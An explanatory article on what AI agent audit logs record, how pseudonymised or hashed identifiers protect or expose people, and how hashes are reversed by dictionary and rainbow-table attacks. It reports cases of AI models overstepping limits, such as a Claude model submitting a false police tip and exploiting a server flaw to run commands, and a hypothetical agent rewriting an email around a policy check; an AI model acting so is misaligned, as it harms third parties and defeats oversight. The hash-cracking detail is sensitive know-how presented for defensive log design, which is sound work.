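# Privacy and oversight in the audit logs of AI agents

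## What an agent's audit log records and whom it can expose

An audit log is a lasting record of a system's actions, which an organisation keeps so that others can check them later. Organisations now keep such logs for AI agents, programs that issue refunds, change bookings or answer customers with little human direction. A reviewer, either a person or a program, reads the log to find out what the agent did, for whom and on whose authority. The log also holds information about customers, staff and people who have never dealt with the organisation, so many organisations replace the names and e-mail addresses in it with codes. How well these codes protect people varies from very well to hardly at all, and a few make the log useless for review.

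### One execution of an agent

An AI agent is built around a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, but it does more than write text. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, defines agents by their ability to act on decisions the model makes while it runs. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026), guidelines from Spain's data protection authority, describes how an agent splits a complex task into subtasks and carries them out with tools. A tool is any program or service the model can call, such as a database search or a payment system.

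An invented retailer with 50,000 customers and 400 staff uses an agent to handle refunds. An execution is one run of the agent on one task, from request to result. One execution starts when an employee, J. Moreau, types that the customer M. Brandt wants a refund for a damaged parcel. The agent's software sends this request to the model together with the retailer's standing instructions. The model replies with a tool call to look up Brandt's order. The software runs the lookup and returns the order, the delivery address and the message Brandt sent to the shop. The model then requests the refund policy, compares the case with it, and makes a second tool call, to pay the refund. Once the payment system confirms, the model writes a closing note to Moreau.

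Rerunning a task does not reliably show what happened the first time. The AEPD points out that a small variation, even a delay in an outside service, can lead an agent to act differently. Google Cloud's *Observability for AI agent developers* cites this unpredictability as a reason to record an agent's reasoning steps, tool calls and outside interactions as it works.

### From access log to trace

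An ordinary access log records little. If Moreau had filled in a refund form, the log would show the time, the account, the page and whether the request succeeded. That is often enough, because a form can do only what its buttons allow. South argues that a click or a submitted form expresses intent as a clear grant of permission that an auditor can check, whereas an agent has to interpret free text, scanned documents or a forwarded e-mail thread. To judge whether the agent interpreted Moreau's request correctly, a reviewer needs the request and all the model's other input.

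Each time an agent runs, it leaves a trace, a detailed record of the prompts, tool calls, arguments (the values it passes to a tool) and results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging each agent's actions, handoffs to other agents, intermediate outputs and relevant context so that investigators can reconstruct the events that led to a failure.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for the data software emits as it runs, has conventions for recording what AI agents do. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a trace as a tree of "spans", each of which records one operation. The top span covers the agent's whole run, and each model call and each tool has its own span below it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for the agent's name, unique identifier and version, and for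 the conversation the run belongs to.

The content fields matter most for privacy. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has fields for the standing instructions, the model's input and output messages, the text of searches, and the arguments and result of every tool call. The two message fields carry a warning that they are "likely to contain sensitive information including user/PII data" (PII stands for personally identifiable information). The fields for tool arguments and results carry a slightly weaker warning that they "may" contain sensitive information. The input field also holds the chat history that the model received, including earlier tool results. Once Brandt's address has been looked up, it can therefore appear again in the record of every later model call in the same execution, and a designer who removes it from the tool's result removes only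 one of several copies.

OpenTelemetry offers three ways of handling this content:

- Record none of it. This is the default.
- Record it directly on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable where privacy rules do not apply or the storage complies with them, for example before a system goes into production.
- Store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, since the separate store can have its own access controls.

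The default makes a poor audit log, though it suits engineers who want to know why an agent is slow. It records model names, tool names, durations and counts of tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The retailer could see that the refund tool ran at 14:32, but not how much it paid or to whom. Defaults also vary between commercial products, even within one company, so designers have to check what data leaves their systems. Grafana, which hosts this kind of data, captures system prompts and messages unaltered in its general agent product, while its ready-made integrations for coding agents send only metadata unless the user opts in.

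The conventions are still changing, and OpenTelemetry had not marked them as stable by April 2026. OpenTelemetry's short notice *Moved* redirects readers to a separate repository for them. Field names in a log from early 2026 may not match those in a later one.

### The refund agent's record

The retailer follows the third option. It keeps the payload (the full messages and tool results) in a separate store and writes a short record to the audit log for each action that moves money. OpenTelemetry's attributes for a tool call cover the tool, its arguments, its result and any error, but not the person who asked, so the retailer has added its own fields for the employee and the customer. The record of Brandt's refund looks like this.

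| Field | Value | Whom it can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 17 November 2026, 14:32:08 | Moreau, for anyone with the shift rota |
| Agent name and version | refund-agent 3.2 | Nobody, if all staff share the agent |
| Requesting employee | j.moreau | Moreau |
| Customer e-mail | m.brandt@example.org | Brandt |
| Tool call | issue_refund | Nobody by itself |
| Arguments | order 88213; reason "damaged, neighbour took it in" | Brandt, through the order number; perhaps the neighbour |
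| Amount | €84.90 | Brandt, for anyone who sees the matching bank statement |
| Result | paid to original card | Brandt, in combination with other fields |
| Payload digest | 64 characters, beginning 7b1e | Anyone in the payload, if someone can obtain or guess its text |

The digest is a short fingerprint of the payload. If anyone changes a single character of the stored messages, they no longer match the digest, so a reviewer who fetches the payload can confirm that it is the text the retailer recorded.

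Brandt's message, in the payload, reads: "The box was already crushed when Mrs Lind at number 14 took it in. I only opened it on Monday because I was in hospital." The retailer needed to know about the damage, but it did not ask about the hospital, and Mrs Lind is not its customer. The AEPD describes the same pattern in the logs of components that serve several purposes at once, such as the language model. It says these logs can accumulate data on the system's users, the people whose cases the system handles, and third parties with no connection to the task.

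The log can also expose staff, who are easy to overlook. One record reveals little about Moreau, but a year of them shows how many refunds Moreau handles, how quickly, and when Moreau takes breaks. The AEPD warns that logs about users can turn into "hyper-surveillance" that goes beyond what privacy and security require. Reviewers can be exposed too. The log identifies a supervisor who approves a large refund, and if the retailer records who opens the log, as it should, those access records show which colleagues and customers a reviewer has been looking into.

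Removing names does not remove all of this. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) includes a test that shows why. An online store has logged everything a shopping agent did on its site for one customer, including what the agent told the store's own assistant. A judge receives the log and descriptions of two people who need the same product and differ only in their private circumstances, and must use the log to pick which one is the customer. If the judge is right more than half the time over many such pairs, the logs are leaking private circumstances. If the log contained Brandt's payload and only one of the two people had recently been in hospital, the judge would easily identify the customer.

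### Identifiers, pseudonyms and keys

An identifier is a value that points to one person, such as Brandt's e-mail address. A pseudonym replaces an identifier, and someone with additional information can tie it back to the person. For example, the retailer could give each customer a random code and write C-41877 to the log instead of Brandt's address. The additional information would be the list that matches codes to customers, which the retailer would store separately from the log.

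Hash functions can make codes without a list. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any input, such as an address or a long document, into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and the procedure cannot practically be reversed. The payload digest in the record is the output of a hash function. If the retailer hashes an e-mail address without a secret, the result is a plain hash. It looks meaningless, but anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash them all and look for a match, which is called a dictionary attack.

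The retailer mixes a secret value, called a key, into the calculation so that people without it cannot produce matching outputs. The result is a keyed hash. The key holder is whoever has the key, or the list of codes in the earlier scheme, and can link pseudonyms to people.

Quasi-identifiers are values that do not identify a person alone but can do so in combination. Many customers receive refunds on 17 November, and several may receive €84.90 over a year, but perhaps only one received that amount on that afternoon. Data are anonymous when no relevant party is reasonably likely to identify a person from them, and who counts as relevant is partly a legal question. A log that uses pseudonyms is usually not anonymous, because it still contains quasi-identifiers and somebody still has the key linking pseudonyms to people.

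A log field that seems to describe only software can also contain a pseudonym. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's identifier, which is unique within its domain, from partial identifiers, which several agents may share. For example, a fingerprint of the underlying model cannot tell apart agents on the same release. "Refund-agent 3.2" is a partial identifier as long as all 400 employees use that version, but if only one employee used it, it would be a pseudonym for that person.

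Accountability requires more fine-grained identification. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for a persistent identifier for every running instance of an agent, linked to the people or organisations it acts for. South describes a model in which the agent's identity derives from one user's login session and remains inseparable from that user's authority.

Suppose the retailer takes this advice, gives each employee a separate instance, and assigns Moreau the one with the identifier agent-7f3a. Later it deletes the employee field to protect staff. The deletion does little to protect Moreau, because agent-7f3a still appears on every refund that Moreau requested and is, by the definition above, Moreau's pseudonym. A colleague who remembers Moreau handling Brandt's case can look up that record, read the agent's identifier and use it to find Moreau's other refunds.

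Going back to one shared agent would fix this but would have a drawback. South observes that services today often log an agent's action exactly as if the user had taken it, so investigators cannot tell the two apart. South proposes a credential with separate identifiers for the person and the agent. This would close the accountability gap, but where each employee has a personal agent, both identifiers in every record would point to that employee.

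### Who may see the log

What a record gives away depends on what its reader already has. Five parties matter for the retailer's log.

- The operator is the retailer itself. It has the customer database, the staff list and any keys, so for the company as a whole every pseudonym is reversible. That need not hold for each department: an engineer who maintains the log may have no access to customer data.
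- The host is a company that stores the log for the operator. Grafana lists prompts, messages, tool calls, tool results and agent names among the data it keeps for customers of its agent-monitoring product. An outside provider of the language model can be in a similar position, since it may log the prompts. The AEPD sees a greater potential impact when third parties run such components, because records from many different activities collect in one place.
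- An outside auditor receives an extract for a particular review. The auditor normally has no customer database, but can ask the retailer questions and search public sources.
- A regulator may start with the same extract and can often use legal powers to demand the rest, including the key.
- An intruder is anyone who reads the log without permission, whether a thief from outside or an employee who is curious about a neighbour. No contract restrains an outside thief, who may also have lists of e-mail addresses from earlier breaches at other companies.

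The refunds desk can therefore link the code C-41877 to Brandt, while the auditor can do so only if the order number or the text of the complaint identifies Brandt. Those permitted to read the log may also misuse it. The risks the AEPD lists include authorised staff breaching confidentiality and organisations reusing logged personal data for other purposes, such as adjusting language models.

### Attribution against exposure

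Keeping no log would not be better for privacy. In *Tech futures*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, counts agents that their operators cannot monitor or stop among the poorly implemented systems that raise the risk of harm to people's data. Wee (2026), in *Trust by design*, describes the problem with autonomous systems as verifying what a system did and under whose authority. Without records, the retailer could not tell Brandt who had looked at the order, or notice that an employee was sending refunds to friends.

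But the fields needed for such checks are largely the ones that expose people. To confirm that someone with the right authority asked for the refund, a reviewer needs the employee field or a substitute for it. To check that the money went to the person who bought the goods, the reviewer needs some identifier for Brandt. The best evidence of whether the agent invented the damage is Brandt's own message, which also mentions Mrs Lind and the hospital. South calls this a "deep tension" because the traceability that audits need also lets others follow a person across services and build a profile. South sees some promise in cryptographic methods that let an agent prove a single claim, such as permission to open a medical file, without revealing its identity, though fitting them to existing standards and regulation remains hard.

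The conflict is much sharper for some fields than for others. If staff share the agent, its version, the tool's name and the result code reveal a lot about the agent and little about anyone else. Most of the difficulty comes from the fields that record the employee, the customer's address, the arguments and the payload. Hashing every field would make the harmless ones harder to use and would not solve the problem of what Brandt wrote in the message.

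## Deciding what a reviewer must be able to establish

A designer who decides which fields to hide only by how sensitive they are will probably make some reviews impossible. It helps to list the questions a reviewer has to answer and check how much each answer depends on knowing who someone is, since most can be answered without a name.

### When a log can settle a question

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a log must contain for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. It divides the verdict into five parts and derives one property from each.

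- Action recoverability means that the log shows what happened in enough detail to reconstruct it. If a log records a database call but not the query or the result, the auditor knows about the call and little else. OpenTelemetry's default settings produce a log of this kind.
- Lifecycle coverage means that the log includes blocked attempts, retries and approvals. Suppose a policy check stops an agent's e-mail, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. From a log that holds only the e-mail that went out, nobody can tell whether the agent was getting around the check.
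- Policy checkability means that a program can work out from the log whether the agent followed a given rule.
- Responsibility attribution means that the log links an action to everyone and everything behind it, for example from the user to the agent to a tool to an outside service.
- Evidence integrity means that an auditor can trust the record. The scale runs from no protection, through logs that only allow additions and logs whose entries are chained together by hashes, to digitally signed entries that an outsider can verify.

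Policy checkability matters most for choosing which fields to record. Nian and colleagues limit it to structural policies, which are rules that a program can check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior approval". A check can find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log has too little information to decide. They prove that a rule is undecidable if even one field it needs is missing from every step that could be relevant to it, however many events the log contains.

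The retailer requires refunds to go to the customer who placed the order. To check this, a reviewer needs to compare the customer on the order with the customer who received the money. If the retailer deletes its customer fields, nobody can check the rule for any refund, however much other data the retailer keeps.

Replacing the fields with pseudonyms hinders a reviewer much less than deleting them, because the rule depends only on whether two values are equal. If each customer always gets the same pseudonym and no two customers share one, two pseudonyms match exactly when the original identifiers do, so the reviewer can still check the rule. Pseudonyms do not work for rules about the value itself. A reviewer cannot tell from C-41877 whether the customer lives in a country the shop delivers to.

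Nian and colleagues class privacy as a constraint on how organisations collect, keep and redact evidence, rather than as a sixth property. They suggest selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries as ways to respect it. They acknowledge that comprehensive audit records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. They have not established which of these methods would leave a log good enough for an audit.

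Their experiments leave this open too. In one, a program called Aegis intercepted agents' tool calls, checked each call against a policy and wrote a signed record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model usually takes to reply, so speed is a poor reason not to log. But Aegis records every call's full arguments and output, which contain much of the personal data. The experiment therefore shows that detailed logging is feasible, but does not show that pseudonymised logs are sufficient. The researchers also used their own tools in all their experiments and have not yet run a complete audit of a deployed system.

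### Eight review tasks

The five properties concern a single execution, so they do not cover patterns that appear only across many refunds. The verdict also records who was responsible but not who suffered the consequences. The retailer needs to identify both those patterns and the people affected, which gives it eight tasks.

| Task | Fields it needs | Identity it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which agent and version acted | Agent name and version, model version, version of the standing instructions | None |
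| 2. Who authorised the action | Requester, approver, their roles at the time, the spending limit in force | Consistent pseudonym; real identity if someone must answer questions |
| 3. In what order the steps happened | Execution identifier, step numbers, blocked attempts, retries, approvals | None |
| 4. Whether the data belonged to the right person | Customer in the request, owner of each record the agent opened, recipient of the money | Pseudonym consistent within one execution |
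| 5. Whether the same person recurs across executions | Customer and employee in every record | Pseudonym consistent across the log |
| 6. What the content said | Messages, tool arguments, tool results | None, but the text often identifies people |
| 7. Whom the agent harmed, and whom to tell | Affected people and organisations, a way to reach them, what happened | Real identity |
| 8. Whether the record is complete and unaltered | Record numbers, digests or signatures, totals from another system | None |

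Recording which agent acted (task 1) takes little privacy away from staff as long as they share the agent. If version 3.2 misreads a refund policy that version 3.1 read correctly, the retailer can use the record to find every refund that 3.2 paid. Identifying the agent afterwards without that record is much harder. Nian and colleagues tested a method that embeds a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote what. When all agent identifiers were removed, the method's agent-level attribution rate was between 21% and 25%, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods they tested. That is an impressive result for a log without names, but keeping the agent's name would be far more reliable for the retailer.

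For authorisation (task 2), suppose refunds above €200 need a supervisor's approval. The reviewer has to see that a supervisor approved the refund before the agent paid it, and that the supervisor was not also the requester. Two pseudonyms and two roles are enough. Nobody needs Moreau's name unless Moreau approved their own request and someone has to talk to them about it. In practice, the log may not trace a call back far enough. Aegis recorded which component carried out a call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

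Pseudonyms work well for checking whether the data belonged to the right person (task 4). If the agent swaps two digits of Brandt's order number and opens order 88231, the log shows that C-41877 asked for the refund and that the order belongs to C-20954. The reviewer can establish the error without learning either name. The retailer could instead export only a comparison fact, a statement its own software computes, such as "the records do not belong to the requesting customer". No customer pseudonym then leaves the company, but the reviewer has to trust that software.

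Pseudonyms can also produce false alarms. If the retailer derives one pseudonym from Brandt's e-mail address and another from Brandt's account number, the log will show one customer as two. The software should convert all of a customer's identifiers to a single internal customer number before it creates the pseudonym.

Detecting recurrence (task 5) depends on pseudonym scope, the range of records in which a person keeps the same pseudonym. If customers get a new pseudonym for every execution, a reviewer can still check each refund, but nine refunds that Moreau sends to one friend look like refunds to nine customers. Pseudonyms that last a year make the pattern easy to find, but they also give the reviewer a year's history of every customer and employee, which makes each of them easier to recognise.

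A reviewer can judge content (task 6), for example whether the agent invented the damage, without knowing Brandt's name. But the reviewer has to read Brandt's message, including everything else it reveals.

Only notification (task 7) always requires a real identity, and even then the reviewer may not need to know it. The reviewer can report that the agent showed C-20954's address to another customer, and the key holder can look up C-20954's name and write to them. This works only for people who have been given a pseudonym by the retailer, and Mrs Lind has not. To reach outsiders like her, the retailer needs the content or a record of where the agent sent things.

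### A false tip to the police

An incident from July 2026 shows why reviewers need to know the order of an agent's steps and be able to find the people affected. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this incident and several others. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It filled in and submitted the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the website gave no description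 of the perpetrator and that Claude left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. To decide whether the model disobeyed or the instructions had a gap, a reviewer needs to see the instructions, the page, the text of the tip and the submission, in sequence. A log that ended with the text would not show whether the tip was sent. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports another case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before that step.

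Earlier steps can also explain a later one. Bot Mutiny describes a Claude model that could not reach a university's scientific tool. The model found a script on the university's server that would return any file, and used it to copy the script's own code. It then found a flaw in that code and exploited it to run commands on the server. From the full sequence, a reviewer can establish without identifying anyone that the model was working around an obstacle instead of stopping, which is how Anthropic characterises most of the cases. The last step alone looks like an unprovoked attack.

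Telling those affected took longer. According to the police department's account in ABC News, the model submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October (8 October according to Anthropic). The police called the delay "unacceptable", although they had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report, so better contact details in the log would not have helped much. Once Anthropic had found the tip, however, it needed to know whom to tell. If it had hashed every web address in its records with no way to reverse the hashes, it might have known that a model had misled a police department but not which one.

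Readers of the public report did not need the same information. Anthropic notified each government agency involved but left the organisations unnamed in the report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. In the published text of the tip, a bracketed placeholder replaces the street. Anthropic still had the full details, which it needed to produce the redacted version.

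Anthropic's searches for other incidents also show how a review can miss an incident when nobody has tampered with the records (task 8). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. The scan found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, but it missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. The missed set contained a fourth case, from January.

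Digests show that a record is unaltered but not that the reviewer has all the records, so they would not have prevented this. Record numbers help, and the retailer can compare the number and total value of refunds in its log with the payment system's independent figures. Hash chains and signatures can also reveal later changes, but they make it harder to delete personal data when the law requires it.

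Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. If Anthropic had replaced those addresses with unlabelled hashes, the first stage would have had much less to detect.

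### Checking how an agent handled personal data

A reviewer who suspects that an agent has mishandled personal data faces the same difficulty. Nian and colleagues give "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" as an example of a rule that their framework cannot yet decide. To apply such a rule, a program must first recognise which information could identify the customer.

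*AudAgent* (Zheng, 2025) presents a tool that tries to check, while an agent is running, whether it follows its privacy policy. Several language models first read the policy and vote on what it says. They produce a list of data types, each with the conditions for collecting it, the purposes for using it, the third parties that may receive it and how long the organisation may keep it. AudAgent then monitors what the agent exchanges with the user and with outside services. A detector built on Presidio, a program for finding personal data in text, labels sensitive items by type. AudAgent uses a graph of broader and narrower terms to match these types to the policy's wording, for example to connect an IP address with "location information". Finally, it checks whether the policy permits what the agent is doing with data of that type.

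Using AudAgent, Zheng found that many agents, including some running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to handle US social security numbers through third-party tools. AudAgent can block such operations, but only if it recognises the number. If a log contained only a hash in place of the number, a reviewer could not tell whether the agent had sent a social security number, an order number or a harmless reference code.

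The retailer can avoid this problem by running the check before it replaces anything and logging the types of data without the values, as in "sent to courier: delivery address, telephone number". But the reviewer then can't see what the detector misses. If the detector does not treat Brandt's remark about being in hospital as health data, and the agent forwards it to the courier, the log will not show that health data was sent. Nobody can correct that later without the original message, which is a reason to keep the payload for a while under stricter access.

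### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves most of these choices to the organisation. Its logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in certain products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys. The retailer's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk. An agent that assessed customers' creditworthiness before letting them pay in instalments probably would, and so would a system that used the refund log to evaluate Moreau's performance.

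Three provisions deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs that it controls.
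- Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

The Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

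For most systems, Article 12 does not require particular fields or anyone's name, so an organisation could plausibly comply with a log that cannot show whether the same customer appears more than once or whom to notify. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. For these systems, the log must record when each use began and ended, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

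The six-month minimum may also be too short for some reviews. It would have covered the Philadelphia tip, which Anthropic found after 72 days. But Anthropic didn't find the January break-in until August, and deleting the transcripts after exactly six months would have destroyed the evidence by then.

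## Testing whether hashed identifiers can be reversed

An organisation that keeps its log for six months or longer has to allow for someone copying it in that time. The way the organisation replaced the names determines what the copy reveals. Plain hashes are a poor replacement because an attacker can reverse them with a dictionary attack.

### How a dictionary attack works

Suppose the retailer replaces m.brandt@example.org in its log with the SHA-256 hash of that address. SHA-256 is a widely used public hash function whose output is usually written as 64 characters. Someone with a copy of the log can recover the address in three steps:

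1. Make a list of e-mail addresses that could be in the log.
2. Hash each address with SHA-256.
3. Look for each result in the log. If one matches, the address that produced it is the one the retailer hashed.

The attacker hashes each candidate only once, however many records the log has, because one result can be compared with all of them.

The attacker also has to know which hash function the retailer used and how it formatted the addresses, for example whether it converted them to lower case. Both are usually easy to work out. The length of the codes narrows down the function, and an attacker who is also a customer can find their own refund by its time and amount, then try functions and formats until their address produces the code in that record.

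*Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), a study for Australia's statistics office, calls it a "persistent misunderstanding" that hashes are impossible to reverse, because this holds only for inputs chosen at random from a set too large to search. Australians have fewer than 400,000 different surnames, and a computer can hash them all in seconds. *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (2017), which criticises a similar scheme at the UK's statistics office, puts the minimum size of such a set at 2^112 equally likely inputs. Any list of customers, staff or telephone numbers is far smaller.

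### What a search costs

The time needed to try every candidate is the number of candidates divided by the number of guesses per second. Specops' *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?* (2026) gives current speeds for Hashcat, a popular program for recovering passwords from their hashes. An RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, computes about 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes per second. It was faster than two AI accelerators that cost about ten times as much, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X, so an attacker doesn't need a data centre.

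The table applies this speed to identifiers that an agent's log might contain. An IPv4 address is a number that identifies an internet connection, written in the older but still common format. A MAC address is a number that identifies a piece of network hardware, such as a phone's Wi-Fi chip.

| Hashed identifier | Candidates | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses of the retailer's customers | 50,000 | 1.8 microseconds |
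| IPv4 addresses | 2^32 (4.3 billion) | 0.16 seconds |
| Ten-digit phone numbers | 10^10 (10 billion) | 0.36 seconds |
| MAC addresses | 2^48 (281 trillion) | 2.8 hours |
| Random 128-bit customer codes | 2^128 | 390 billion billion years |

The figure for MAC addresses overstates how hard they are to recover. The first half of an address is a prefix that identifies the manufacturer, and most possible prefixes are unassigned. *Practical Hash-based Anonymity for MAC Addresses* (2020) cites an estimate of 4.1 × 10^11 remaining candidates, which the same card could search in 15 seconds.

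Real searches are slower than benchmarks suggest, sometimes much slower. In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* (2022), Hagen, Weinert and colleagues studied messaging apps that upload hashed phone numbers from a user's address book to find out which contacts use the service. Official numbering plans allow about 758 billion mobile numbers, which they reduced to 118 billion by checking against Google's number-validation software and WhatsApp's registration system. At the benchmark speed for SHA-256, searching all 118 billion on an RTX 2070 SUPER, an older gaming card, should have taken about 40 seconds. The program Hashcat took about 25 hours in one mode, because it handled each of the many short blocks of numbers separately, and about an hour and a half in another. Another program, John the Ripper, took 134 seconds to search for 10,000 hashes and 302 seconds for a million.

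Even with these delays, plain hashes of phone numbers and addresses can be reversed quickly. A search for ten-digit phone numbers would take about 13 minutes on the newer card even if it ran 2,200 times slower than the benchmark, which is roughly the worst ratio that Hagen and colleagues measured. Hashing 50,000 addresses takes less time than starting the program.

An attacker can recover only the addresses on their list of candidates. The retailer's marketing department has the complete customer list, and so does any company that sends the retailer's newsletters. An outside thief has to use addresses from other sources and will miss some customers. But an employee who wants to know whether a particular neighbour is in the log needs to test only that neighbour's address.

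### Taxi drivers and e-mail addresses

In 2014 New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission released records of more than 173 million taxi trips in response to a freedom of information request. Each record gave the times and places of pickup and drop-off. The commission had replaced the driver's licence number and the taxi's number with hashes produced by MD5, an older function.

One driver appeared to be doing an implausible amount of business. Pandurangan, a software engineer, recognised that driver's code as the MD5 hash of the single character "0". The supposed driver was a data error, but the match showed that the commission had used MD5 without a secret. Logs of AI agents can easily contain similar clues, because a missing customer number or a test account also produces a hash that anyone can recognise.

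Pandurangan then counted about 22 million possible values, since taxi licences had six digits, or seven starting with a 5, and taxi numbers followed a few fixed patterns. Hashing all of them took less than two minutes, and restoring the original numbers throughout the data took less than an hour on about ten computers. Public lists connected licence numbers to drivers' names, so anyone could then work out a driver's gross income or infer where they lived. Researchers needed each driver to have the same code throughout the data, but the commission could have used random codes for this without revealing the licence numbers.

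E-mail addresses have no fixed pattern, so an attacker cannot list every possible one, but lists of real addresses are plentiful. Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan, in *Four cents to deanonymize* (2018), cite an estimate that about five billion addresses exist. The RTX 5090 could hash that many with SHA-256 in about 0.2 seconds. They describe four ways to collect candidates: leaked databases, marketing lists, programs that harvest addresses from websites, and guesses that combine common names with common patterns, such as name.surname@domain.com. Earlier studies had recovered between 42% and 70% of hashed addresses with simple methods and limited resources. The marketing company Datafinder charged $0.04 to reverse one hashed address, promised to recover 70%, and for a further fee added the person's name, postal address and phone number.

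A smaller test reversed some hashes with little effort. Gravatar displays a user's picture on many websites, and the picture's web address contains a hash of the user's e-mail address. *Gravatar Considered Harmful* describes how a blogger collected about 13,000 of these hashes and ran Hashcat on them for a few minutes with a modest graphics card. Hashcat recovered more than 1,000 Gmail addresses, reversing about 8% of the hashes.

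A curious employee with the customer list could probably recover almost every address in the retailer's log, and an outsider could recover perhaps half. The outsider's share would be a poor measure of safety even if it were lower, because addresses that have leaked before are the easiest to recover, and the people they belong to never agreed to the greater risk.

### Rainbow tables and salts

An attacker can also do the hashing before obtaining any log. In January 2024 Beijing's justice bureau announced that a forensic institute had identified people who sent files over AirDrop, Apple's feature for sharing files between nearby devices. According to TechTarget's *China claims it cracked Apple's AirDrop can track senders*, the institute found hashes of senders' phone numbers and e-mail addresses in the logs of phones that had received files. Parts of some hashes were hidden, and the institute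 matched them using a "rainbow table" it had built from mobile numbers and e-mail accounts. Researchers from the PrivateDrop project, which studied AirDrop, had told Apple in May 2019 that attackers could recover contact details from their hashes.

The simplest precomputed table stores every candidate next to its hash. Lookups are easy, but Hagen and colleagues calculated that such a table for their 118 billion mobile numbers would take up 4.7 terabytes with SHA-256. A rainbow table is much smaller because it stores only the first and last values of long chains. To build a chain, the attacker hashes a phone number, uses a fixed rule to turn the hash into another valid phone number, hashes that, and repeats this many times. To reverse a hash from a log, the attacker continues the chain from that hash until it reaches a stored end, then rebuilds the chain from its beginning. The number just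 before the hash is the phone number that produced it. With a rule designed for phone numbers, Hagen and colleagues could recover more than 99.99% of mobile numbers, in under 50 milliseconds each, using a 30.4-gigabyte table that fits on a cheap memory stick.

The standard defence is a salt, a random value that the organisation mixes into each identifier before hashing and stores beside the data. A table made without the salt is useless, and if the salt is long enough, nobody can prepare tables for every possible salt.

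A salt does not stop a fresh search, however. An attacker who copies the log usually copies the salt too and can add it to every guess. If the retailer uses one salt for the whole log, hashing all 50,000 addresses still takes 1.8 microseconds. If each record has its own salt, the attacker has to repeat the search for every record. For 50,000 records, that takes 2.5 billion hashes, or about 0.09 seconds.

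Salting each record separately would hinder the reviewer much more than the attacker. Brandt would get a different code in every record, so the reviewer could no longer see that two refunds went to the same customer, or even that the customer on an order was the one who received the money. When a reader of *Four cents to deanonymize* suggested salting, Acar replied that companies that need their hashes to match across platforms cannot use it. The reviewer of an agent's log likewise needs hashes to match within that log.

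### Slow hashes

Systems that store passwords often hash them with deliberately slow functions, such as bcrypt. The user hardly notices the delay at login, but an attacker has to wait through it for every guess. The retailer could hash e-mail addresses the same way, with one fixed salt so that each customer keeps the same code.

If each guess takes 0.1 seconds on one processor core, 50,000 guesses take about 83 minutes. Each guess takes billions of times longer than with SHA-256 on a graphics card, but 16 cores would still finish in just over five minutes.

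Graphics cards also speed up guessing against slow hashes. In *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, a thread on Hashcat's forum, maxdha (2025) reported about 9,900 guesses per second on each card with bcrypt set to 1,024 rounds. At that speed, one card would try every entry in the retailer's customer list in five seconds. Specops's figure for bcrypt on the same card is about 30 times higher because Hashcat's benchmark uses fewer rounds. A designer estimating the protection should therefore use the speed for the number of rounds they have chosen.

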